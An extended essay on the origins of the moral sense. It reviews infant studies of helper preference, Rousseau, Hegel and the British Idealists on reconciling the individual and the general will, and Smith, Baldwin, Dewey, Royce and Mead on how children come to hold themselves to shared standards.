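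Film alone can't be the problem, though. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, used video calls to show 24 infants recorded puppet shows in which one rabbit returned a bear's lost ball and another ran off with it. Twenty-two of the infants then looked longer at the rabbit that had returned the ball. The study used a different scene from the hill and measured looking instead of reaching, so it shows that some procedures work, but not that the original one does.

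The same experiments suggest that the ability, if it exists, is fragile. Woo and colleagues showed another 48 infants one rabbit that behaved the same way every time and one that broke its pattern on the last of its five turns. Only 27 looked longer at the rabbit that had been more helpful overall, and the infants showed no sign of noticing the change. A further group, who saw the exception first, showed no preference. A preference that a single lapse can upset would be little help in judging other children on a playground, since nearly all of them push in sometimes.

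It is also unclear whether the preference is moral. An infant who watches one puppet help another may conclude that the first is nice, or only that the two are friends. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* notes that several earlier findings fit either interpretation. Studies of how infants expect a character to treat somebody *new* are more informative. Zeng, Gill and Sommerville (2026), in *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, found that infants aged 12 to 24 months expected a character who had protected a victim to divide things fairly between two others. In one experiment they expected an aggressor to be unfair, but in a second they had no clear expectation. Infants that age have already had a year or more of family life, and an exploratory analysis linked their inferences to how much social contact they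 had.

Newborns have had almost no social experience. Hamlin and colleagues showed five-day-old babies pairs of short looping videos, and the babies looked longer at scenes of approach or helping than at scenes of avoidance or hindering. In *Kindness counts*, a University of British Columbia news item, Hamlin argues that babies who sleep most of the day and see poorly at a distance are very unlikely to have learned this entirely from experience. That seems right, and the finding is the best evidence here for an inborn contribution. But it supports only an inborn tendency to watch some interactions more than others, and doesn't show whether the babies think any better of the helper.

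### What an inborn core would leave to social life

Hamlin (2013), in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, describes the strongest version of the view that the moral sense is inborn, in which people have an innate moral core that stays essentially intact throughout life and limits how later experience can shape their morality. If so, some moral codes should be much harder for children to learn than others, however consistently adults teach them. Experiments on what babies look at or reach for cannot show such a difference. Early brain activity does not settle how much of morality is innate either. *From action to ethics*, which defends the view that morality develops through interaction, accepts that different kinds of helping are associated with different patterns of brain activity, but argues that social activity itself shapes the brain.

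Dahl and Srinivasan note that even nativists, who think the moral core is real, leave it to culture to elaborate. In *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025) propose that infants may have a core concept of justice with four aspects: impartiality, a concern with what agents do, obligatoriness and conflicting claims. They find some evidence for the first three in infants and toddlers. Ross thought no principle could settle conflicting claims in advance, and much of what children argue about involves such claims, such as whether the boy on crutches may go ahead of someone who has waited longer. Some philosophers argue that an evolutionary origin would be a reason to distrust moral beliefs, but that is a separate question.

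The largest gap is in explaining the child's own conduct. Infants start hitting people more often at around the age when they have seemed to prefer helpers, so a liking for kindness in puppets evidently does not stop a baby from hitting her brother. She also gives up nothing by reaching for the helper. The girl at the slide has to apply the standard to herself when she would rather go first, and an inborn preference for helpful characters does not explain how she comes to do that.

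## What is it to reconcile individual and general will?

The girl at the slide wants to go first, and she also wants the line to be fair. Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a similar division in citizens in *The Social Contract* (1762). He held that each citizen has a particular will, directed at his own interest, and also shares in a general will, directed at the common good. He thought that people who obey laws expressing the general will obey only themselves, and so remain free.

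### Rousseau's two wills

In the chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, Rousseau distinguishes the general will from the "will of all", which is only the sum of what people want for themselves. Suppose five households look after a road that needs ten days' work a year, two from each. Three of them propose to excuse themselves. This would save each of the three two days and raise the other two households' work from two days each to five. If each household votes for its own advantage, the proposal passes by three votes to two.

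Rousseau says that if we take away from the particular wills "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another", the general will remains. Here the gains and losses are six days each, so they cancel. This leaves the interest that all five households have in a usable road, which the proposal does nothing to advance. If the voters had asked whether the proposal was good for the village, all five might have voted against it.

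Even a unanimous vote may express only the will of all. Bosanquet gives an example in *The Philosophical Theory of the State* (1899). Themistocles persuaded the Athenians to spend the revenue from their silver mines on a fleet, which later fought at Salamis, instead of sharing the money out. Bosanquet imagines that Themistocles had failed because each citizen preferred his own share. The citizens would all have agreed, but only because each happened to reach the same conclusion by considering his private interest.

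Rousseau argued that citizens who lose a vote and resent having to obey were mistaken about what they themselves, as citizens, willed, because they were voting on whether the law conformed to the general will. He added that this holds only while the majority still has the qualities of the general will, but counting votes can't show whether it does. The two households that now have five days' work each would be right to say that they were outvoted and not mistaken.

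### Hegel's ethical life

G. W. F. Hegel looked for the common good in institutions more than in votes. In the *Philosophy of Right* (1821) he objected that Kant's morality was too abstract to tell anyone what to do. For example, a father knows that he has to collect his daughter from the playground at five because he is her father, and he couldn't work this out just from the rule that he must act on principles everyone could adopt.

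Hegel called the customs and institutions that give duties this content "ethical life", and divided it into three spheres. In the family, people care for particular others out of love. In civil society, which covers work, trade and the courts, they earn their own living but come to depend on one another, and join trade associations whose standards they adopt. In the state, they are citizens who share a purpose wider than that of any family or trade. In *'My station and its duties'*, the philosopher Robert Stern (2013) quotes Hegel's claim that a person's duties are "prescribed, expressly stated, and known to him within his situation".

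Hegel also claimed that these duties are not alien to the person who has them. The father cares about many things, including his daughter, as a member of a family, rather than as a detached individual on whom fatherhood was later imposed. So in doing his duty, he also does something he wants.

This describes a happy family well, but many people have felt at home in roles that were unjust. Hegel restricted the claim to a rational state, one that upholds its citizens' freedom. Without that restriction, his argument would justify whatever roles a society assigned.

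### What makes a social duty binding?

Suppose the father would rather stay with his friends than go to the playground. Stern distinguishes three explanations of why he must go.

On a *hybrid* account, collecting her is right for reasons independent of anyone's commands, and it is a "must" for him because part of him wants to do something else. Stern finds this account in Kant, who thought a perfectly good will would do the same things without experiencing them as duties. On a *social command* account, an act that is already right becomes obligatory because the community requires it. On an *identificatory* account, he must go because he could not stay away and still be the person he takes himself to be.

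Korsgaard defends an identificatory account, on which obligations come from what a person's identity forbids. She thinks people recognize this when they say "I couldn't live with myself if I did that". G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso may identify with his role as deeply as any father does with his. Korsgaard accepts that the Mafioso would then have obligations to the Mafia, though she thinks his identity as a human being is more fundamental. The opposite case seems to me at least as awkward for a simple version of the theory. It implies that a father who has never thought of himself as one has no obligation as a father to collect his daughter, even though he is the kind of father who needs that obligation.

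Readers often attribute the identificatory account to the British Idealists, philosophers who were influenced by Kant and Hegel and prominent from about the 1880s to the 1920s. Stern thinks this is a mistake about T. H. Green and F. H. Bradley, who made "my station and its duties" famous.

Green argued in his *Prolegomena to Ethics* (1883) that everyone who acts deliberately is seeking their own satisfaction. When the biblical Esau sells his birthright for a meal, he acts on an idea of himself as finding his greatest good, for the moment, in eating, whereas hunger alone would move an animal. Good people also seek self-satisfaction, but they differ from others in where they look for it. Green thought true satisfaction lies in developing one's capacities as a social being who treats others well, and that this has value regardless of what one happens to desire. But people have other impulses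 too, and when these conflict with the ideal, it takes the form of a command.

Green preferred this hybrid account to any theory based on a lawgiver. His reason resembles the Euthyphro objection. If a lawgiver has authority only by following the good, then people's duties already come from the good. This argument applies whether the lawgiver is God or society.

Bradley, who had attended Green's lectures, thought a command needs a commander. In *Ethical Studies* (1876) he objected that on the divided-will view, one part of a person gives the order and another carries it out. The part that receives the order never obeys, so he called the order a "sham-imperative". It isn't certain that Bradley had Green in mind, but the objection would apply to him.

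In the chapter "My Station and Its Duties", Bradley tries to keep what is right in two theories he has just criticized. Hedonists see that morality must have something to do with a person's own fulfilment, but they reduce fulfilment to pleasure. Believers in "duty for duty's sake" see that morality makes demands on us, but they don't specify what those demands are. Bradley argues that a place in a community supplies what each theory lacks, writing that "we have found ourselves, when we have found our station and its duties". A doctor, for example, has specific duties that serve other people and make use of her abilities.

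This sounds like the identificatory account, and the philosopher A. John Simmons cites the passage as its classic statement. But Stern points out that Bradley also says the state "speaks the word of command". Stern thinks Bradley brings in identity to answer individualists, who hold that society is only a collection of people, that individuals can flourish outside it, and that its authority must take away their freedom. These claims are harder to maintain if people owe much of what they are to their society. On Stern's reading, Bradley uses the claim about identity to defend the state's authority to command, and the duty still comes from the command.

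I find this reading plausible, though Stern relies partly on treating the book as a Hegelian dialectic, in which each chapter corrects the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bradley's Moral Philosophy* notes that Bradley denied using Hegel's method systematically.

The case of Eichmann showed that a social demand can be at most a *necessary* condition of moral obligation. A defender of the social command account must therefore say that the demand creates a duty only if the act is right anyway, or if the society is legitimate. Green would presumably ask what the demand then adds. The best answer is that many good acts are not obligatory. It would be good of the father to coach the children's football team, but nobody has grounds for complaint if he stays at home. A community's demand could turn such a good act into one that he owes to others.

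Whether a demand is even necessary is less clear, and Bradley himself came to doubt it.

### Bradley's doubts about his own doctrine

Bradley thought that a person with a gift for art or science may have a duty to use it. Society cannot rightly impose this duty, because the work may do nobody else any good. He assigned such duties to what he called "ideal morality", where the "ought" comes from a person's sense of falling short of what he could be. This is close to the hybrid account he had criticized in Kant.

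He also raised doubts about the community itself. It may be rotten, and then a man who does what his station requires may be doing wrong. Even a fairly healthy society is still developing, so its morality will contain contradictions, and nobody can work out their duties just by looking at it. And no one ever fully finds themselves in their station, as the doctrine promised they would, because everyone still has bad impulses.

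Scholars disagree about how much of the doctrine is left after this. Many, including Richard Wollheim, Stewart Candlish and Peter Nicholson, have held that Bradley mostly kept it and added ideal morality as a supplement, or as a fallback when social norms are corrupt. Dina Babushkina argued in 2019 that he rejected it. On her reading, he accepted only that moral obligations may coincide with the duties of a station, and he thought a social requirement is morally binding only if it is justified from an ideal point of view.

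The two readings differ on a clerk whose job is to process an unjust eviction. On the supplement reading, his job gives him a moral duty to process it, which ideal morality may override. On Babushkina's, he never had that duty. The example of the artist fits the supplement reading because it only adds to the list of duties, while the possibility of a rotten community fits Babushkina's reading better because it casts doubt on duties already on the list. On either reading, Bradley did not think doing one's job was the whole of morality, although critics have often said he did.

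### Bosanquet's real will

Bernard Bosanquet kept more of the doctrine than Bradley, and he tried to show that even a citizen who resents a law may be willing it. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. What a person wants at any given moment, his *actual* will, is only part of what he wants, and often conflicts with the rest.
2. To find out what he wants on the whole, we have to correct each of his wants in the light of what he wants at other times.
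3. We also have to bring the result into harmony with what other people want, after correcting their wants in the same way.
4. The will that would emerge from a complete correction is his *real* will, even if he would not recognize it.
5. A real will aims at a good that he shares with others, so it is the general will.
6. The habits and institutions of a community are the "standing interpretation" of its members' private wills. They are imperfect, but they express the general will more completely than the ideas in anyone's head at a given moment.
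7. So when institutions that on the whole serve this will compel him to do something, he is obeying himself, and we can say without contradiction that he is "forced to be free".

The first two steps are common sense. Someone who wants another drink at midnight also wants to be fit for work in the morning, and may say later that he didn't really want the drink. Bosanquet's own example is John Stuart Mill's view that the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery. Bosanquet takes the reason to be that a will to give up all further willing contradicts itself.

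The third step needs much more support than it seems to. A person can make his own plans consistent without making them fit anyone else's, as a careful burglar does. Bosanquet would reply that the burglar has not understood his own good, since a person's true interest is also a common one. But he would then be assuming most of what the argument was supposed to prove.

The sixth step is meant to solve a problem that Bosanquet found in Rousseau, who distrusted factions and wanted each citizen to vote without consulting the others. Bosanquet objected that such a vote would only add up isolated private opinions, and so produce the will of all. *On Bernard Bosanquet's "The Reality of the General Will"* (Stern, 2014) explains the alternative he proposed in an 1894 paper. A student and a businessperson may disagree about most political questions because they occupy different positions in the same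 society. Each therefore knows something about the common good that the other doesn't, and families, firms, associations and elections bring this knowledge together. This is a good reason to think that institutions can contain more wisdom than any one member has, but a weaker reason to think that they express what every member wills, since the student and the businessperson may also just want different things.

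### Hobhouse's objection

In *The Metaphysical Theory of the State*, the sociologist L. T. Hobhouse (1918) attacks Bosanquet's argument at several points. He had been making notes on Hegel in a London garden in 1917 when German bombers flew over, and he came to see the raid as an outcome of the doctrine he was reading about.

He imagines showing an ordinary man, John Jones, the life that his "real" will supposedly demands. Jones finds no room in it for his appetites or his wish to get the better of other people, and when someone tells him that these desires contradict each other, he answers "Consistency be hanged!" He might come to want the harmonious life, but only by becoming a different man. So the will that Bosanquet calls real is one that Jones *ought* to have, and his present, contradictory will is just as real. Bosanquet can't dismiss this present will as a set of passing whims either,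 because a man's deepest passion, or his conscience, may also conflict with what his society wants.

Hobhouse also denies that similar wills add up to one will. Even if reason led everyone to the same principles, they would still be separate people, alike in the way two red roses are alike. This matters when somebody uses force, because a legislator who threatens John Jones with prison will not feel Jones's craving or serve his sentence, whereas a man who makes himself get up early bears the discomfort himself.

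Hobhouse's most serious charge is that the doctrine removes any limit on coercion. If a way of life expresses Jones's real will, then forcing him to live it does not interfere with his will, and his protests show only that he is a poor judge of it. Rulers can then claim to know what citizens want better than the citizens do. Bosanquet says in a footnote that "actual individual assent is not needed". Hobhouse thought the law might sometimes be right to make a man give up drink or join the army, but he thought it a mockery to call the man free in doing what he most resents. A free citizen is entitled to have others hear his view and take it into account, even when the decision goes against him.

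Bosanquet opposed despotism, and *Liberalism, Bosanquet and the Theory of the State* (Sweet, 1995) collects the evidence. He supported representative government and universal suffrage. He thought the state should use force only if something was frustrating an important human capacity, if removing the obstacle would free more capacity than the restriction suppressed, and if it was better for people to do the required act, whatever their motive, than not to do it. He approved of public schools on these grounds and opposed a state guarantee of work for everyone. He also accepted that citizens may have a duty to rebel when the matter at stake outweighs the whole value of the existing social order.

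These replies show that Bosanquet didn't want what Hobhouse feared, but they don't fully answer the objection. Somebody has to judge which capacities matter and what would release them, and a ruler who claims to know the citizens' real will can claim to know this too. As Sweet presents the view, an individual can't judge purely for himself that the state has failed or appeal merely to his private interests.

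In *Welfarist and Moral Justifications of the Strong State*, Dimova-Cookson defends the real will itself. She thinks Hobhouse makes the change in John Jones sound like a religious conversion, whereas Bosanquet meant that most people, as they grow up, come to do their duty because they think it good rather than because they fear punishment. She adds that Hobhouse's own understanding of liberty as personal growth requires such a change. She also cites Bosanquet's 1917 reply to his critics that a person who sees a reason to rebel has a *social* duty to do so. A conscientious objector, for instance, typically thinks the war is wrong for everyone, not just inconvenient for him.

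This makes the real will much less mysterious, but Jones may not want something now just because he could come to want it. A father may make his daughter wait her turn and tell her that she will be glad of it one day. He may well be right, and that may be a good reason to make her wait, but she is still waiting against her will. A government that says the same to adults needs further justification, and Hobhouse was right that calling their future will their "real" one does not supply it. Dimova-Cookson herself accepts that Bosanquet's view would suppress forms of self-expression that clash with the common good.

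### Submission, coincidence and endorsement

Much of this dispute arises because "reconciling" the two wills can mean different things. Suppose the five households have kept the rule that each does two days' work, and a farmer who wanted to be excused turns up to work.

He may have *submitted*, going only because his neighbours would fine him if he stayed away. His conduct then fits the general will, but his private will is unchanged.

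His interests may *coincide* with the rule. He carts his own grain along the road, so keeping the road in good repair is worth more to him than two days' work. He comes willingly, but would stop if he sold the cart. Interests can just as easily coincide on the wrong thing, as with the Athenians who each preferred silver to ships.

Or he may *endorse* the rule. He thinks each household ought to do its share, and treats this as a reason to come even when he would gain by staying at home. He doesn't have to enjoy it, and may still wish he had been excused. A person can also endorse obeying a law without endorsing the law itself. Hobhouse describes a citizen who obeys a law he thinks wrong because he believes a society can't hold together if dissenters ignore its decisions.

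Green, Bradley and Hegel all wanted people to endorse their society's institutions, and hoped that those who did would also find that their own good coincided with the common good. Bosanquet's argument shows at most that a person *would* endorse those institutions if he thought everything through. If he hasn't thought it through and the police make him comply, he has submitted to the institutions without endorsing them.

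Endorsement also does not settle the question of authority. The Mafioso endorses his code, and the clerk may sincerely believe in evictions. But endorsement is the only one of the three that involves a moral sense, since a person can submit to a rule, or profit from it, without judging it right or wrong. The girl at the slide has reconciled the two wills in this sense when she waits because she thinks the others should have their turn, even though she still wants to go first.

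## How does a child come to hold itself to a common standard?

If the girl at the slide is to wait because the others should have their turn, she has to judge her own wish from somewhere other than her own place in the line. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), compared this to judging size by eye. The hills outside looked smaller than the window from his desk, and he could compare their sizes properly only by imagining himself equally far from both. Our own interests also look large because they are close to us. To weigh them fairly against a neighbour's, we have to see both as a third person with no tie to either of us would. Smith called this imagined onlooker the impartial spectator, and thought we consult him so habitually that we hardly notice.

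Smith's best-known example is a European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man is sorry but sleeps soundly, although he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger in the morning. Yet the idea of sacrificing all those lives to save his finger would horrify him. Smith infers that the judgment of the spectator holds him back, since he feels too little benevolence for that to be the reason. The spectator sees him as only one person among many, and would think other people right to resent him if he put himself so far ahead of them.

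Smith thought we learn this from being around other people. A person who grew up alone would know no more about his own character than about his own face, because he would lack the mirror of other people's reactions. For the final edition, Smith added an account of what he called "the great school of self-command", a phrase quoted in AdamSmithWorks' *The Importance of Self-Command*. Parents indulge a small child's temper but schoolmates do not, so the child learns to limit its anger to what they will tolerate.

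This explains why a girl would control herself in front of her playmates. It is less clear how she moves from responding to their actual reactions to imagining a spectator who judges her after they have gone home. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin tried to describe that change step by step.

### Baldwin's two selves

Baldwin denied that children start with a clear idea of themselves and then discover other people. He thought they build both ideas out of the same material, in three stages. The philosopher John Dewey (1898), in his *Review of Social and Ethical Interpretations in Mental Development*, gives a clear summary of them, which a girl watching her father blow on his soup can illustrate:

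1. *Projective.* The girl has noticed that people are much harder to predict than things. Her father's blowing is one more puzzling thing that he does.
2. *Subjective.* She imitates him. This takes effort, and the effort makes her aware of herself as the one who is doing it. She also finds out what blowing on soup is like.
3. *Ejective.* She reads her own experience back into other people. She now supposes that her father found his soup too hot, and she expects her little brother to blow on his.

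A child's idea of herself consists largely of what she has taken from other people, and she understands them largely through what she has found in herself.

How she thinks of herself also depends on who is with her. Her little brother no longer surprises her, and with him she is bossy and sure of herself. Baldwin (1897), in *The Genesis of the Ethical Self*, calls this her habitual self. Her father still does things she can't anticipate, and with him she is teachable and eager to copy, which Baldwin calls her accommodating self. In his view, she has a single idea of herself, which shifts between these two poles.

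Neither the habitual self nor the accommodating self gives the child the idea that she *ought* to do something. Baldwin illustrates this with a man who finds a tramp at his door in a district where no charity could look into the case. If the man sees someone unfortunate and hungry, his accommodating self wants to make an exception and help. If he sees a professional beggar who will drink the money and encourage others to come, his habitual self wants to send the tramp away. If he felt only one of these impulses, he would act on it and think no more about it. But if he feels both, he will worry afterwards that he did wrong, whichever he chose. He must therefore be measuring both impulses against some further standard, and Baldwin points out that people in this position tend to ask someone who understands the neighbourhood better.

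Baldwin thought earlier theories of the moral sense had each mistaken one of the two selves for the whole. Custom theories hold that an act feels right when it follows established habits. Baldwin objected that people often feel they ought to act against their habits, and that if the theory were true, a regularly cruel man should come to feel that cruelty was right. He added that organisms develop only by modifying their habits, so it would be odd if departing from habit felt wrong. Sympathy theories, among which he included Smith's and Darwin's, identify goodness with giving way to others. They imply that a man who gives his rent money to anyone who asks for it is better than one who keeps his family housed.

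These objections work against the simplest versions of each theory. A custom theorist can reply that what feels right is what the group habitually does, which may well conflict with one member's habits. Baldwin is also unfair to Smith, who used the earthquake to show that sympathy is too weak to explain conscience. Smith's impartial spectator would presumably consider the man's family as well as the tramp. This spectator seems much like the further standard Baldwin wanted, and Baldwin's contribution is his account of how a child acquires such a standard.

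### The boy and the apple

The account begins with puzzles that children meet at about age two. A boy sees that it pains his father to punish him. His mother refuses him a biscuit when she would obviously like to give him one. She isn't doing as she pleases, and she isn't giving way to him either, so neither of his two ways of understanding people fits her. He dimly senses that something has authority over his parents, as they have over him.

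When he obeys, he has the same experience from the inside. If his father tells him to do something he doesn't want to do, he acts against his own preferences, so he is not following his habitual self. But he is not simply going along with his father either, because then obeying would not be hard. Baldwin agrees with Bain that commands teach a child morality, but he thinks the child learns mainly by carrying them out. The boy discovers how the required acts feel and what results from them. After many mistakes, he also discovers that his father and mother, who often seem to want different things, agree about much of what he should do. He begins to form an idea of someone who acts as this family law requires. Baldwin calls this the *socius*, the self conceived as a member of a set of social relations, under a law common to all of them.

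Suppose the boy once obeyed his father's order to leave an apple alone, and he now comes across it again when nobody is there. His habitual self wants to eat it. His accommodating self is mildly inclined to do as his father said, but Baldwin thinks greed would quickly win if these were the boy's only motives. The boy hesitates because he can now also imagine himself as a boy who obeys without a struggle. He may still eat the apple, but if he does, he falls short of an idea of himself that he has started to regard as his own. For Baldwin, the sense of obligation is the boy's sense of the gap between himself and that idea.

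This is rather close to the view that conscience is an internalized parent. Baldwin says that when the authority moves from the father to the boy's own mind, it is "not a whit changed in nature". The main difference is that the boy takes the law to apply to everyone. He insists that his brothers and sisters keep it too, and protests when his father lets one of them off. Baldwin thinks the boy can hardly do otherwise, because he understands other people through his own experience. To see his little brother as exempt, he would have to see him as not quite a person, like a doll. The law also limits the father, whose family would laugh at him if he ordered them all to write a book.

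Neither observation proves as much as Baldwin wanted. The family may laugh only because they can't write books, not because they think the father has overstepped his authority. A boy who complains that his brother got away with something may just resent that he didn't get away with it himself, and Baldwin admits that the children watch one another with "jealousy". The boy's complaint would be better evidence if it were about a wrong that made no difference to him, as the girl's is at the slide.

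Baldwin concludes that morality is "a habit of violating habits". He distinguishes a habit of *action*, such as grabbing apples, from a habit of *acting* in a certain way, such as looking for what the law requires and then doing it. The boy can acquire the second sort only by repeatedly breaking habits of the first sort. Even good behaviour can be a habit of action. If the boy had left apples alone for so long that he no longer thought about it, he might have to break that habit to give one to a hungry friend. Baldwin also thought the search for the law never ends, because the child outgrows each person who represents it. When his father turns out not to know everything, he looks to a teacher, then to a book, and then to God.

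James Tufts, in his *Review of Social and Ethical Interpretations of Mental Development*, doubted that Baldwin's account fits most children. He thought that few have parents who visibly submit to a law, and that many see the parent as above the law. He also thought Baldwin made too much of obedience and too little of praise. Parents constantly say "That is a good girl", and a child learns from their words and looks to value some acts and not others. She then comes to care about the approval of a wider circle of people, and Tufts thought this carried her from heteronomy to autonomy.

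He also offered a simpler explanation of the "ought". A child's interests are narrow at first but widen to include her brother's happiness. When she is tempted to take his toy, these wider interests conflict with a narrower one, and she feels the conflict as obligation. On this view, she doesn't need the idea of a law. But the view has trouble explaining duties to people she doesn't care about, who may include the boy who pushes in at the slide.

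### Dewey's criticism of imitation and obedience

Dewey agreed with Baldwin that the moral self is social, but thought that neither imitation nor obedience could explain it.

Dewey argues that adults see imitation where the child is doing something else. Babies take up a father's sounds when they are already babbling eagerly, so his sounds help along something they were trying to do anyway, though an adult watching would naturally say they were copying him. Before that period the same sounds have no effect on them, and after it they lose interest. Much of what children learn from their parents doesn't resemble what the parents do, as when a father holds out a coat and his daughter puts her arms into the sleeves. Dewey concludes that people imitate one another mostly because they already share a way of life, which makes imitation more an effect of living together than a cause of it.

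He also thought Baldwin's two selves did not match real children. Children do boss their dolls and younger siblings about, but they also pet and nurse them, and learn a lot by trying things out on them. A child complies with adults when she has a fair idea of what they expect, but not when they baffle her. She may also comply out of calculation, or to deceive them.

Dewey's objection to obedience is more fundamental. A father's command is not moral merely because it is a command, since bullies give commands too, and the boy's compliance is not moral merely because he obeys. Dewey suggests that the father is better seen as an interpreter. Suppose he has forbidden the apple because it is the last one, and the family is keeping it for a pie that everyone will share. The father understands this and the boy does not, so the boy can learn from the order about a situation he is part of. The boy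 ought to follow the law of that situation, which his father did not make up. If his father had forbidden the apple only to show who was in charge, the boy could have learned to obey him but would have learned nothing about right and wrong.

Dewey noticed that Baldwin sometimes comes close to saying this. The wise neighbour who advises the man about the tramp cannot give him orders, and the man consults him only because the neighbour understands local conditions.

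Dewey's view gets some support from the finding that infants obey their mothers more readily when hurting someone than when making a mess. Still, Baldwin is right that a child often has to obey before he understands why, since when tempted he may have only his father's word to go on.

A situation also probably has more than one law. The family could keep the apple for the pie or give it to whoever is hungriest, and either arrangement would make sense. Dewey judged a moral idea by whether it made people's activity together more effective and harmonious. But a household can run smoothly because the daughters do all the washing-up. Smooth running alone can't settle whether a standard is good, which is a different question from how a child learns it.

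### Royce on the self and its loyalties

In *Self-consciousness, Social Consciousness and Nature* (1895), the philosopher Josiah Royce argued that people become aware of themselves only by contrast with others. A child who struts while playing soldier, hides from strangers or seeks praise is thinking of herself as someone other people can see. Royce thought that a child who grew up with only lifeless nature for company might not even become as self-conscious as "a fairly educated cat".

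He inferred that nobody starts out as a pure egoist whom morality must persuade to care about others. Even a thief wants other people to keep finding it worthwhile to save valuable things. Everyone with conscious aims wants to preserve some social relations, and the moral question is which ones. This is a useful correction, but it sets a rather low bar for altruism, since the thief cares about his victims only as a source of things to steal.

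In his later lectures, *The Philosophy of Loyalty*, Royce (1908) described how an external standard can become a person's own. We first learn what we ought to do from parents, teachers, playmates and custom, and this external standard often feels like a threat. Loyalty, which he defined as willing, practical and thoroughgoing devotion to a cause, changes this. A ship's captain who stays on board until everyone else is off serves something larger than himself, but he has made the cause his own. A review in The Spectator (1908) quotes Royce's description of loyalty as a synthesis of natural desires, social conformity and a person's "own deliberate choice".

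That would reconcile the private will with the shared one, in that the captain endorses what his position demands. But Royce grants that a man can be loyal to a bad cause, so the captain is in the same position as Korsgaard's Mafioso until someone explains which causes deserve loyalty. Royce defined a good cause as one that promotes loyalty among people in general, which at least excludes gangs that live by betraying everyone else.

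### Mead's play and games

George Herbert Mead studied under Royce at Harvard and later became Dewey's colleague in Chicago. He agreed with Royce and Baldwin that there is no self without other selves. But Mead (1909), in *Social Psychology as Counterpart to Physiological Psychology*, rejected their view that a child first discovers other selves by imitating them. To imitate someone, he argued, she must already be aware of him as another self who is doing something. When one animal in a herd bolts and the rest bolt after it, the first has set off the others' instinct to run, and they have not imitated it. Mead thought the important thing was that one individual's act prompts another's, usually a *different* one, and that communication began in cooperation. Fay Karpf, in the 1932 history *American Social Psychology*, credits him with shifting attention away from imitation just as experiments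 were starting to undermine it.

Mead uses speech to explain how a child comes to see her own acts as others do. Two dogs circling each other before a fight keep adjusting to each other's movements, but neither knows what its own growl means to the other. People, however, hear their own voices much as others hear them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead* quotes an example in which someone asks another person to fetch a chair for a visitor. Asking makes the speaker inclined to fetch it too, and he gets it himself if the other person is slow. Mead calls this taking the attitude of the other. The speaker begins to respond to his own words as the other person does, which involves more than predicting what that person will do.

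George Herbert Mead never published a book. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead* explains, his most famous work was compiled after his death from students' notes and unpublished manuscripts, so relying on its exact wording is risky. But an essay he published himself, *The Genesis of the Self and Social Control* (Mead, 1925), sets out the most important steps by which a child comes to hold itself to a common standard.

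The first is play, in which a child takes one role at a time. A girl pretends to be a shopkeeper, then a policeman, then a mother scolding a doll, and she may speak as the mother and answer as the child. She learns what it is like to treat someone as a mother does, but what she does as a policeman has no bearing on what she does next.

In a game with rules, a child has to keep everyone's role in mind at once. Mead's example is baseball. The player at first base tries to catch the ball there before the batter arrives. To be in the right place, he must know what the fielder who picks up the ball and the catcher will do, and where the batter is heading. These roles fit together because the rules and the aim of the game connect them. As he learns them, the others' expectations combine into a single attitude that he takes towards his own play. Mead calls this the *generalized other*, the attitude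 of the whole group, which a person learns to take towards their own conduct. Baldwin's boy starts from particular people who give him orders, whereas the attitude in Mead's game belongs to no particular player and need not come from anyone's orders.

*Mind, Self, and Society* (Mead, 1934, published posthumously) uses property to explain how this produces rights. A dog will fight any dog that tries to take its bone, but a man who says "This is my property" appeals to an attitude towards property that everyone in the group shares, including his neighbours. He can't claim the right without recognizing that others have it too. Likewise, when the girl at the slide says "It's my turn", she relies on a rule that she would have to accept if the boy said the same to her. Mead thought that such common attitudes make up a person's principles, and that a person whose conduct they guide has character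 in the moral sense.

He adds that a game can have a stronger hold on a child than her family or community does, because she can grasp all of it. A six-year-old understands what everyone in line for a slide is doing, but not much of what a town council does, or even why her parents are worried about money.

A card cheat is an awkward case for this theory, because he knows what the other players expect and couldn't cheat without knowing it. If taking the attitude of the group were enough for a moral sense, the cheat would have one. Mead would answer that a person belongs to a group only so far as he lets its attitude *control* what he does, for the sake of a common end, and the cheat does not share that end. This seems right, but much then depends on why a child comes to share the end, and Mead says little about that beyond observing that children go through a period of wanting "to belong".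 The youngest children in the sticker experiment knew the norm of sharing before they followed it, so they had some grasp of the group's attitude but did not yet let it control them.

Mead distinguishes the "me" from the "I" to try to avoid making people into copies of their group. EBSCO's *George Herbert Mead* describes the "me" as reflecting social expectations and the "I" as the active, spontaneous self. When a fielder has the ball, the "me" is his awareness of what his team wants from him, and the "I" is what he does about it. Until he throws, neither he nor anyone else knows whether the throw will be brilliant or terrible. Similarly, the girl at the slide may know that everyone expects her to take the next turn, and find herself giving it to the boy on crutches. Mead thought that people who defy their group can do so by appealing to a wider community. But the "I" only names the part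 of the girl's conduct that the group's expectations leave open, and doesn't explain why she was generous instead of pushing in.

### What would tell the three mechanisms apart?

Baldwin, Dewey and Mead each emphasize a different mechanism. For Baldwin, a child copies and obeys particular people, then applies their rules to everyone. For Dewey, the child takes part in activities with others, who help her see what those activities require. For Mead, she learns to respond to her own conduct as everyone else involved would. Dewey's and Mead's views are fairly easy to combine, since joint activity can be where she picks up the attitudes she learns to take toward her own conduct. Both views conflict with Baldwin's over whether she needs someone to imitate and obey.

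Their evidence could not show which of the three views was right. Baldwin relied largely on children he had watched at home, and his critics cited children they knew. Even his best observation, that siblings police one another, fits all three views. A boy may protest about his sister because he thinks his father's rules apply to her too, because she is spoiling something they are doing together, or because he sees her as the rest of the family would.

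An experiment could provide better evidence by teaching children a new three-player game. One player drops marbles down a chute, one turns a wheel that sorts them, and one catches them. The rules set how many marbles each may keep. Some children would watch an adult play one role and copy him. Others would learn the same role by playing it with two partners, without a demonstration. A third group would play for just as long but rotate through all three roles. The experimenter would then leave each child alone with a chance to take extra marbles, and later let the child watch a stranger break the rules.

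If imitation matters most, the children who copied the adult should keep to the rules at least as well as the rest. If joint activity is enough, the children who learned by playing should do better than those who copied, although nobody showed them what to do. If Mead is right that taking every role matters, the children who rotated should do better still, especially at noticing when the stranger wrongs a player whose role the other children never had.

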